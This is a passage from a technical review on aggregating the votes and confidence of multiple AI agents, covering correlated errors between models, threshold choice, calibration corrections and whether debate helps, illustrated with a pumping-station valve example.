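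The other measure is the error that remains in an infinitely large majority. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each agent has a hidden score on each case and makes a mistake when the score passes a cutoff. The score is the sum of a part that all the agents share and a part of the agent's own, both normally distributed. The correlation between two agents' hidden scores is called the latent correlation. As the group grows, the agents' own parts average out, and the majority is wrong whenever the shared part makes each agent more likely to be wrong than right. This happens with probability

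Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is one agent's accuracy, ρ is now the latent correlation, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For agents that are right 80% of the time, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. With a latent correlation of 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives 1.09, and Φ(−1.09) is 14%. A single agent is wrong in 20% of cases, so even an unlimited number of such agents would remove less than a third of the error.

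The two correlations are on different scales. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37, so two agents are both wrong in about 10% of cases rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Eight such agents are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Using the latent 0.6 in the first formula would wrongly give 1.5.

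Both formulas are simplifications, and they can disagree. Suppose agents are right 95% of the time on half of all cases and 65% of the time on the other half. The ordinary correlation between their errors is 0.14, so the effective number of votes cannot exceed about 7. A normal model with the same accuracy and correlation predicts that the majority would still be wrong in 5% of cases, however many agents vote. But with enough agents the majority would almost never be wrong, because each agent is right more than half the time on both kinds of case. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the general condition that shared causes of error put a lower limit on a majority's error rate exactly when they can push the group below chance. An operator therefore needs to know whether some cases mislead most of the agents at once, which a single correlation doesn't show.

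### Measurements on 28 models

Li and Hai measured latent correlations on four tasks in which models approve or reject each item. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim (400 items), whether a solution to a maths problem was correct (400), whether a program was correct (357), and whether an answer was true or a popular misconception (400). They tested 20 models with downloadable weights, from ten families, and eight hosted models from different providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model judged each item four times, once with its most likely answer and three times with some randomness, which produced 174,384 votes.

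Asking the same model again added almost nothing. The median latent correlation between random samples from one model was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. This fits the small gains that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found from repeated sampling.

Using different models helped, but their errors were far from independent. Downloadable models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many agents would be wrong 4% of the time at a correlation of 0.24 and 18% of the time at 0.85, so the choice of models matters a great deal. The averages exclude pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, because such votes give no stable estimate.

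Larger committees brought correspondingly modest gains. Li and Hai score a committee by its loss, which is the share of good items it rejects plus a weighted share of the bad items it accepts. The weight reflects how common and how serious such mistakes are. Increasing the committee from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss by 21% in fact checking, 13% in code review and 11% on misconceptions. In mathematics, where many of the small models performed close to chance, it raised the loss by 3%.

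The models in the main experiment had to answer in one word. Li and Hai also let eleven downloadable models reason step by step first. Among pairs measured both with and without reasoning, the latent correlation on bad items fell by 0.19 in fact checking and by 0.11 on misconceptions with reasoning. The changes in mathematics and code review were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimated correlation for the hosted models fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.84 in fact checking and from 0.78 to 0.76 on misconceptions, but the fact-checking figures come from at most three pairs. Reasoning seems to make weaker models' errors somewhat less alike, but there isn't enough data to tell whether it does so for stronger models.

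### Choosing a threshold when errors are correlated

Correlated errors also affect how many approvals a committee should require. Li and Hai used half of the items to estimate each model's accuracy and the correlations between their errors. From these estimates, they chose the threshold with the lowest expected loss, then tested it on the other half. They repeated this for five values of the cost factor. The table gives the average loss, multiplied by 100.

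| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Best threshold, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the total 15.7% reduction comes from taking accuracies and costs into account, which doesn't require knowing the correlations. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but contributed only a further 1.73 units (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). They made more difference to predictions of a committee's performance, reducing the typical error in the predicted loss from 0.193 to 0.088. When all of a committee's votes came from one model, choosing the threshold reduced the loss by only 2%.

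When all three agents at the station report "open", the probability that the valve is open is 98.0% if their errors are independent, but 95.5% if C copies B. If starting the pump by mistake is 25 times as bad as waiting by mistake, the pump should start only when this probability is above 96.2%. An arbiter that assumed independence when C was copying B would therefore start the pump when it should wait.

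A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. Li and Hai describe a committee of nine whose errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones. Approval by all nine is then weaker evidence that an item is good than approval by eight, because when members wrongly approve a bad item, they tend to do so all together.

### Do models from the same developer share more errors?

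*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It applies this measure to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

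Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared characteristic contributed. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.6 points more often than two average models. In a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance.

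The effect of accuracy suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike. One partly harmless explanation, from Kim and colleagues, is that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and better models may choose them more often. But when several agents give the same nearly correct answer, it skews a vote as badly as any other shared error.

Shared mistakes also make a model less reliable as an arbiter. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones, the judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

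Models from different companies can also be closely related. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

In Li and Hai's raw data, by contrast, the latent correlation on bad items was lower within families (0.48) than between them (0.60), but the two groups also differ in model size, accuracy and task. After adjusting for accuracy and task, Li and Hai estimate that belonging to the same family changes the correlation by −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.06. A third study, Bugaud's *Hidden Clones* (2026), compared 17 models that answer questions about images and again found more similarity within families. On its largest test, the ordinary correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.

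The results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Each of Li and Hai's items has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and the correlation measures how often they are wrong together. Kim and colleagues measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A common origin could affect which wrong answer models choose without making them wrong together more often.

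The families also differ. The HuggingFace leaderboard includes many models that users adapted from the same base models, and Bugaud's largest family includes three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. Li and Hai's largest family consists of six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models adapted from the same trained network probably share more errors than models of different sizes that share only a name and maker.

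The estimates also differ in precision. Kim and colleagues' 60,726 HuggingFace pairs come from only 349 models. Each model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the published margins of error are probably too narrow. Li and Hai allowed for this by resampling whole models, but they had only 405 pairs from 20 models.

The three studies show that errors are already highly correlated between unrelated models, and that belonging to the same family may raise the correlation modestly. Agents that run on the same base model with the same prompt and data are close to copies of each other. Using different base models reduces this overlap, but the agents still should not be treated as independent.

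### A vote on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right. Four models did better than the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar strength gave similar answers regardless of who made them. For example, Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's.

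Majority voting was almost ten percentage points more accurate than choosing a model at random, since the average model was right on 74.6% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. The vote did not beat the best model, but an operator can identify that model only by using questions with known answers. Correlated errors still made the vote much less accurate than it could have been. If 15 models that were each right 74.6% of the time made independent errors, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

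At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is poor evidence for Manrique and colleagues' inference that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

### Different prompts

The easiest way to seek variety is to give the same base model different instructions. Nitarach tried this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level maths problems. The system ran gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem and took a weighted vote. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, it solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Nitarach then replaced some of the prompts with instructions to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it.

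| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All the same (average of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| Five original, three different | 40 |
| Three original, five different | 40 |
| Two of each of four kinds | 38 |

Mixing prompts brought no clear gain, but the table doesn't support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety makes the results worse. Each mixture was run only once, and the unmixed system's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.7. The lack of a clear gain may be partly because the alternative prompts were weaker, since using any one of them for all eight attempts gave an average below 39.3. Switching to a smaller model had a much larger effect, reducing the average to 31.0.

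Nitarach argues that different prompts could not help because the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated. The calculation behind this claim cannot detect correlation. It estimates the correlation separately for each problem, from the number of correct attempts out of N, and the algebra always gives −1/(N − 1), which is −0.14 for eight attempts. When attempts share errors, nearly all of them fail on some problems and almost none fail on others, so any estimate has to compare problems with one another. Nitarach's estimate also excludes every problem on which all the attempts were right or all were wrong, where shared errors would be most visible.

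### One vote per family

If related models repeat one another's mistakes, one remedy is to combine each family's answers into a single vote. Bugaud tested this on the 17 image models, which came from eight families, with five models from the Qwen2.5-VL family alone. By Bugaud's measure, the 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test. That measure uses the squares of the correlations, which makes the number larger. The formula for the effective number of votes gives only 1.6 to 2.0 when applied to the average correlations Bugaud reports.

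The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions about images. VQAv2 is a general test, TextVQA requires reading text in the image, and GQA covers objects and how they relate.

| Rule | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29 | 82.88 | 64.25 |
| Simple majority | 86.25 | 85.67 | 63.72 |
| Log-odds weights | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| One weighted vote per family | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
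| Weights adjusted for family size and quality | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |
| Trained selector | 87.38 | 86.48 | 66.47 |

Giving each family one vote did slightly worse than ordinary log-odds weights on two of the three tests. It helped on the questions Bugaud calls misleading, where the best model was right but the ordinary weighted vote was wrong. These made up 2.5% of VQAv2, and family voting got 26% of them right. The ordinary vote gets none of these right by definition, so the 26% doesn't measure an overall gain. On another 47.7% of the questions, which both the best model and the ordinary vote got right, family voting lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which slightly outweighed the gain on the misleading questions.

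A family vote discards information about how accurate each family is and how closely its members agree. It gives weak families too much influence. On TextVQA, one of the eight families was a single model that was right only 46.4% of the time. The vote also treats a family that splits three to two the same as one that agrees five to nothing. Shapley and Grofman's bloc method avoids this second problem. At the station, B and C together add 1.10 under this method when they agree and nothing when they disagree.

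Bugaud found that a milder correction worked better. It divided each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4 and multiplied the result by the accuracy of the family's best member. Before the adjustment for accuracy, the five Qwen2.5-VL models together counted for about as much as 2.6 separate models. This correction beat log-odds weights on all three tests, by 0.17 to 0.31 percentage points. The trained selector, which learned from questions with known answers when to prefer a minority's answer, gained 0.61 to 2.45 points. An operator with enough checked cases would therefore do better to train a selector on them than to weight models by family.

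When only the best model from each family voted, eight in all, accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points on VQAv2 and did not change on GQA. It fell by 0.74 points on TextVQA, probably because the Qwen2.5-VL family was especially good at reading text and lost most of its votes.

### Different data and instruments

Changing the model cannot correct an error that is already in the data, but a second source can at least reveal it. Suppose the station's motor log and another record, such as downstream pressure, are each wrong in 5% of cases, independently of each other. Both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. In another 9.5%, only one is wrong, so the records conflict and the arbiter knows that something needs checking.

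Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions depended on a resolution that the models had not received, and at most one of the 15 models got either right. Another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Adding a sixteenth model would have helped little with these questions, but supplying the documents might have let the models answer them correctly. The shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment likewise often began with the specification that every agent had to follow.

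Instruments can share faults too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system. Two sensors of the same design can also freeze at the same value. For the valve, a flow meter and a switch on the valve stem would be better than two flow meters, provided they don't depend on the same power supply or data connection.

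To find out whether two agents share errors, an operator has to count how often both are wrong on cases with known answers. This takes more cases than measuring accuracy, because joint errors are rarer. If two agents are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. In 300 checked cases, that means three joint errors on average, compared with nine if the true rate is 3%, so 300 cases would usually be enough to reveal the difference. With 50 cases, the expected counts would be 0.5 and 1.5, which are too close to tell apart.

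### The pumping station with copied reports

At the station, agent A reports that the valve is closed, and B and C report that it is open. The table shows how the strength of the evidence changes as B and C share more errors. A's errors are independent of theirs throughout.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | C copies B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C both wrong | 9% | 20% | 30% |
| Ordinary correlation | 0 | 0.52 | 1 |
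| Effective votes of B and C | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Accuracy of a simple majority | 86.8% | 78% | 70% |
| Probability that the valve is closed | 62% | 75% | 79% |

If C is a copy of B, its report adds no information, so the log-odds sum is −2.20 + 0.85 = −1.35, and the probability of "closed" rises from 62% to 79%. An arbiter that still counted C as a separate source would choose the right state but with too little confidence. If A had also reported "open", counting C separately would have made the arbiter too confident.

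A simple majority loses more accuracy. B and C always agree, so they outvote A whenever it disagrees, and the majority's accuracy falls to 70%, the same as B's. An arbiter that follows A is still right in 90% of cases.

Shared errors also matter when agents disagree. Suppose A and B are both wrong in 8% of cases instead of the 3% expected under independence, while C is independent of both. B alone is then wrong in 22% of cases and A alone in 2%, so when the two disagree, A is right 11 times as often as B. If their errors were independent, A would be right about 4 times as often. Given C's report of "open" as well, the probability that the valve is closed is 82%, which is higher than if C had copied B.

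## How sure should the group be of its combined answer?

The arbiter needs an accurate probability as well as the likelier answer. Suppose a pump should start only if a valve is open, and two agents, each 80% confident, agree that it is. If their evidence is independent, the probability that they are right is 94%. If they partly repeat each other, it may be only 84%. "Open" is the likelier answer in both cases, but if starting the pump by mistake is ten times as bad as waiting by mistake, the pump should start only when the probability is above 91%. It should therefore start in the first case and wait in the second.

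### Where an agent's confidence comes from

Language models write text in short pieces called tokens and compute a probability for each possible next token. The probability of the tokens in an answer can serve as a confidence score, if the model's provider reveals it. An agent can also state its confidence as a number when asked. A third option is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of samples that give the most common answer.

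An answer's token probabilities depend heavily on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models to questions from four datasets and measured each answer's probability after different prompts. The average was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a confidence figure. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76. An arbiter that compares token probabilities should measure them all after the same prompt.

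Stated confidence is a poor guide to token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual cases. Models trained to follow instructions, as most agents are, stated less accurate confidence than versions without that training. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-trained models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

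Agreement among repeated samples can be just as misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 participants drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, in 77% of cases GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those high-agreement cases, compared with 48% overall, so high agreement was only a weak sign of accuracy. Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose most common answer was right 64% of the time when agreement was high, compared with 52% overall.

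The share of agents that vote for an answer can also misstate how likely that answer is to be correct. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, found that unanimous groups of three models were wrong 18% of the time. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that this share understated accuracy when independent agents spread their wrong answers over many options, and overstated it when agents had passed their answers along a chain.

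### Measuring and correcting confidence

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The usual method sorts reports into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct reports in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each band. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both, and an agent that always states 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

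The first two agents in the table are the ones used earlier to explain discrimination. Each is right in 70 cases out of 100. The third is right in the same cases as the second, but states 99% confidence where the second states 90%, and 80% where the second states 50%.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 90% (45 of 50 right) or 50% (25 of 50 right) | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |
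| 99% (45 of 50 right) or 80% (25 of 50 right) | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.74 |

Calibration error alone can't distinguish the first agent from the second, because an agent can score zero by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score also rewards an agent for being more confident in the reports that are more likely to be right. The third agent has the worst Brier score of the three, but it is easy to correct. An operator who has checked 100 of its reports can replace 99% with 90% and 80% with 50%, which lowers its Brier score to 0.170. This kind of correction can't improve the first agent, because its confidence never varies.

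With fewer checked cases, it is safer to fit a curve with two or three parameters than to correct each band separately. One common choice, beta calibration, replaces a stated probability p with one whose log-odds are

a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + d,

where a, b and d are chosen to fit the checked cases. When a and b are equal, this multiplies the original log-odds by a and adds d. Setting a and b to 0.68 and d to −0.95 corrects the third agent almost exactly.

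Stan and Napoletano found that about 25 checked cases were enough for the methods they compared. That may be enough for a rough correction, but it is too few to measure an agent's accuracy well. If an agent is right 70% of the time, 25 cases give a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The group could spot an agent that is usually wrong, but it couldn't tell 70% accuracy from 80%.

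### Averaging probabilities or adding log-odds

At the pumping station, the agents' probabilities for "closed" are 90%, 30% and 30%. Their average is 50%, which favours neither state. Adding their log-odds gives 62%, which is correct if the reports are independent.

An average of the agents' probabilities can't exceed the highest one, so it can't reflect the extra support that agreeing reports give each other. When B and C both report "open", the average is 70%. If their errors are independent, they are right in 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of such cases. Even with the shared errors described earlier, they are right in 75%.

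This underconfidence is a general problem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of different, well-calibrated forecasts is never itself well calibrated. A short calculation shows why for two forecasts with equal weight. Let p and q be the forecasts that the valve is open, m their average, and y the outcome, which is 1 if it is open and 0 if not. Because p is calibrated, the average of y × p over many cases equals the average of p², and the same holds for q. The average of y × m is therefore the average of (p² + q²)/2. If m were calibrated, that would equal the average of m², but

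(p² + q²)/2 − m² = (p − q)²/4,

which is positive whenever the forecasts differ. The outcome therefore varies with m more strongly than a calibrated forecast would allow. High averages tend to be too low, and low averages too high.

Averaging can help when the agents are overconfident, because it tends to spread forecasts out, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) found in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. If one agent is 99% sure that the valve is open and another is 99% sure that it is closed, the average is a sensible 50%. But Jose and Grushka-Cockayne point out that the average remains overconfident when the individual forecasts are overconfident and much alike. For example, if both agents are wrongly 99% sure that the valve is open, the average is also 99%.

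Adding log-odds can instead make the group overconfident. If two agents are each 80% confident because they read the same motor log, the sum gives 94%, but 80% is correct because the second agent has added no evidence. If one read the log and the other read an independent pressure record, 94% is correct. The stated probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can be right in both.

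In theory, the best solution is to pool the underlying information instead of the probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan consider this impractical in most cases, partly because human experts often can't identify what their opinions are based on. Software agents can at least attach the records they read, so an arbiter can see that two reports rest on the same log entry. The arbiter still can't see which assumptions the agents share from training, so their combined probability may need a correction even when they read different records.

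### A discount for shared evidence

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) estimated such a correction for pairs of agents in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*. They used 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested 30 pairs, six on each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks covered college-level science questions, yes/no questions about a text, hate speech and, in two cases, a text's stance on a topic. They ran every test with token probabilities and again with stated confidence, after correcting each agent's figures by beta calibration.

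Each agent first answers alone, then reads the other's answer and reasoning and answers again. A gating step keeps the second answer only if the agent's log-odds have risen by more than a threshold, which the researchers fitted for each agent on separate validation cases. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an agent whose confidence rises from 70% to 75% keeps its first answer, while one that rises from 70% to 80% switches to its second. In a variant, only the less confident agent reconsiders when the two start far apart.

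The system then combines the two remaining answers. Let L₁ and L₂ be the log-odds of the agents' confidence in their own answers. If the answers agree, the combined log-odds are

w (L₁ + L₂).

If they disagree, the system takes the more confident agent's answer, with log-odds

w |L₁ − L₂|.

The discount w is a number between 0 and 1. With w = 1, the formulas treat the agents as independent. Two agents that are each 80% confident have log-odds of 1.39 each, so when they agree the total is 2.77, or 94%. With w = 0.6, the total falls to 1.66, or 84%. If one agent is 80% confident and the other 60%, and they disagree, the first agent's answer gets 73% with w = 1 and 64% with w = 0.6.

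The researchers fitted w on validation cases for each of the 30 pairs, using both kinds of confidence and both versions of the method. The fitted value was below 1 in 118 of the 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At the median, two agents count as 1.3 independent ones, the same as B and C in the example with some shared errors. The table gives results for the main version of the method, averaged over the five benchmarks. Its first row uses only one agent's recalibrated confidence after the exchange.

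| | Calibration error, token probabilities | Brier score, token probabilities | Calibration error, stated confidence | Brier score, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the exchange | 0.029 | 0.221 | 0.034 | 0.214 |
| Combined, w = 1 | 0.100 | 0.215 | 0.112 | 0.213 |
| Combined, fitted w | 0.055 | 0.206 | 0.063 | 0.202 |

The discount removed nearly half the calibration error. A single agent's confidence had an even lower calibration error but a worse Brier score, because its answers were less accurate or its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

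The combined confidence was also better at showing which answers to doubt. Elahi and colleagues dropped the least confident answers first and measured the accuracy of the rest at each stage. The main version beat the better single agent for all 30 pairs with token probabilities and for 26 with stated confidence. The answers themselves improved much less. Their correctness score changed by −0.9 to +3.4 points, depending on the benchmark and the kind of confidence.

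In Elahi and colleagues' results, combining the agents' first answers without letting them read each other's reasoning does almost as well as the full method, although they conclude that neither the gating nor the combination works nearly as well alone. With token probabilities, adding the exchange of reasoning and the gate improved the measure based on dropping answers by a median of only 0.08 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With stated confidence, the gain was 0.45 points.

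The fitted w also corrects for errors that don't come from shared evidence. The formula for disagreement assumes that one of the two agents is right, but three of the five benchmarks have three or four possible answers, so both can be wrong. Suppose two independent agents, 80% and 60% accurate, choose among four answers and are equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones. When they disagree, the stronger agent is right 65% of the time, not the 73% that the formula gives. A low w may partly reflect such cases, so an operator should not take a w of 0.65 as a direct measure of how much the agents' evidence overlaps.

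### Why the discount doesn't change the answer

Multiplying log-odds by a number between 0 and 1 brings every probability closer to 50% but never moves one across it. When two agents disagree, the combined answer therefore favors the more confident one, whatever the value of w. The order of cases from most to least certain also stays the same, so the discount cannot improve discrimination. It can still change what the system does. In the opening example, the discounted 84% is below the 91% needed to start the pump.

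A single discount works less well when three or more agents overlap unequally. At the station, w = 0.65 would lower the probability of "closed" from 62% to 58%. But if B and C share errors and A is independent, the correct figure is 75%. The discount moves the probability in the wrong direction because it weakens A's report as much as B's and C's.

The discount can also leave a wrong choice in place. Suppose B and C are each right 80% of the time, but C copies B. Adding all three reports gives "open" a probability of 64%, and the discount reduces this to 59%, so "open" remains the choice. Counting B and C as one source gives "closed" a probability of 69%. To correct the choice, the arbiter has to discount B and C as a group and leave A's weight unchanged.

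With enough checked cases, an operator can instead train a program to estimate which answer is right from the whole pattern of reports. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using features such as the similarity of their answers, each model's confidence and its past accuracy on each dataset. The best version was right 8.1 percentage points more often than a majority vote and 4.6 points more often than the best single model, with lower Brier scores. Training and validation required about 3,200 questions with known answers, far more than most unattended stations could collect.

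### When the cases change

Recalibration assumes that new cases resemble the checked ones. If an agent was right 75% of the time when it claimed 90% confidence on routine readings, the correction turns 90% into 75%. During a storm, the same claim might be right only 50% of the time, but the correction would still give 75%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which confidence based on repeated samples had a calibration error of 0.18 on familiar kinds of question and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones.

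The discount for shared evidence can also go out of date. Suppose B normally reads the motor log and C reads the pressure record. If the pressure record goes offline and C switches to the motor log, C's accuracy may stay at 70% while its errors become nearly the same as B's. Checking each agent's calibration separately would not reveal the change. The operator would have to track how often both are wrong together, or reduce the discount factor whenever two agents start using the same source.

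One response is to keep updating the correction as outcomes arrive. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) tested a method that sorts each model's confidence into three bands and keeps running averages of confidence and accuracy in each. If a model averages 90% confidence in a band but only 60% accuracy, the method multiplies its next confidence figure in that band by about two thirds. For bands with few cases, the method relies more on the model's overall record.

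Armstrong moved nine models from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, to the harder BigCodeBench. Their stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.67 on the new tasks. Continuous updating reduced it to 0.13 when the averages covered roughly the last 25 cases in each band, but only to 0.47 when they covered the last 200. However, averaging over fewer cases makes estimates noisier when conditions are stable. When the method started on BigCodeBench without earlier history, four of five rival methods had lower calibration error.

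The updates also depend on knowing whether each agent was right. When Armstrong's system received the outcome only for the agent it had chosen, calibration error on BigCodeBench rose by 0.30 to 0.34, because models it rarely chose kept their old corrections. This problem is easier to avoid at the pumping station, where all three agents report on the same valve. A single inspection shows which agents were right, provided the system has kept all their reports.

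### When to weight reports by confidence

Confidence can improve the choice of answer if different agents are confident in different cases. Take three independent agents like the second one in the earlier table, each confident in half of its cases and guessing in the rest. If each agent is confident in its own random half, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. Weighting by log-odds raises that to 86%, because a confident agent can outvote two that are guessing. If all three find the same cases easy, both methods are right only 74% of the time. The group can then use confidence to tell which answers to doubt, but not to choose between agents.

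Two equally accurate models can gain different amounts from weighting answers by confidence. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), two training methods produced models that were almost equally accurate on single answers. Confidence-weighted voting over repeated samples consistently helped one more than the other, which the paper attributes to how closely confidence followed correctness.

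If confidence isn't corrected, the most overconfident agent can decide the group's answer. Suppose B is still right only 70% of the time but claims to be 97% sure that the valve is open. Its weight rises from 0.85 to 3.48, more than A's 2.20, and the combined probability of "open" rises from 38% to 89%. Averaging reduces the effect but still gives 59%. A claim of 100% would have infinite log-odds and determine the answer whatever the others reported, so any system that adds log-odds needs an upper limit on confidence.

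This happens with real models too. Armstrong had 18 models write programs for BigCodeBench and state their confidence. When exactly one model in a pair was right, it was the more confident one only 42% of the time. Models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. A vote weighted by stated confidence chose a working program for 13.9% of tasks, and recalibrating each model separately raised that to 27.9%. Part of the gain came from how the system broke ties, but breaking them at random still left a gain of 12.8 percentage points. Separate corrections can change which agent wins, unlike a discount applied to the whole group.

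Without checked cases, agents' stated confidence is a poor basis for weighting their answers. Stan and Napoletano's method ignores stated confidence and relies on each agent's record on checked cases. Its calibration error was only 0.016, and it chose the right answer 1.7 percentage points more often than a plain vote.

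## Does it help if the agents argue first?

So far, the arbiter has combined reports that the agents wrote separately. The agents could instead read one another's reports and revise their own before the arbiter decides. The best argument for this is that each agent may have evidence that would change another's answer.

### What ideal reasoners would do

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree. If they start from the same probabilities (a common prior) and update them by Bayes' rule on what each has observed, their current probabilities for a claim must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each reasoner knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis added in 1982 that honest reasoners who keep telling each other their probabilities reach agreement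 in a finite number of rounds, because each figure is evidence of what the other has seen.

If the three agents at the pumping station were ideal reasoners who knew one another's accuracy, each would add the others' log-odds to its own. All three would then give "closed" a probability of 62%. An arbiter that then added up their new log-odds would wrongly get 82%, because each already includes all three reports.

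As *TRACE* (2026) points out, this convergence happens whether or not the claim is true. It can also leave evidence unused. Suppose the valve is open exactly when two switches are in the same position, each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and each agent sees a different one. Both agents give "open" a probability of 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If either agent mentioned the position of its switch, the other would know whether the valve is open. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that in some games, agents that exchange opinions until they agree nearly always fail, although perfect play would nearly always succeed.

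Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that language-model agents meet Aumann's conditions poorly. Two copies of the same model nearly share a common prior, but different models do not, even if their training data overlap. A model may also contradict itself when a question is reworded, which a Bayesian reasoner never does. Debating agents see one another's messages, but the confidence they state is often a poor guide to how likely they are to be right.

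Konigsberg usefully distinguishes two sources of disagreement. Agents that have seen different records can learn from each other. But if one model gives two answers to the same prompt, the difference is sampling noise, and discussion can't uncover a missing observation because there isn't one. Konigsberg's main objection is less useful. It holds that language models have no beliefs about the world, so a disagreement between two models is evidence about the models and not about the claim. This goes too far, since a flow sensor has no beliefs either, but its reading is evidence because it depends on the flow.

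The form of the messages matters too. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a yes/no puzzle in which Alice sees the first and third of three clues and Bob sees the second. The first clue moves the probability of "yes" from 50% to either 70% or 30%. The second then moves it up or down by 15 points and the third by 10, in a direction that depends on the earlier clues as well as the new one. If the clues move the probability to 70%, then 55%, then 45%, and the two exchange probabilities, Alice announces 70%, Bob 55% and Alice 45%, which is the correct probability given all three clues. If they exchange only the more likely answer, Alice says "yes" and so does Bob. Bob would have said "yes" whatever his clue was, so Alice learns nothing and repeats "yes", although "no" is more likely. With these numbers, exchanging only answers leads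 to the less likely answer in a quarter of cases.

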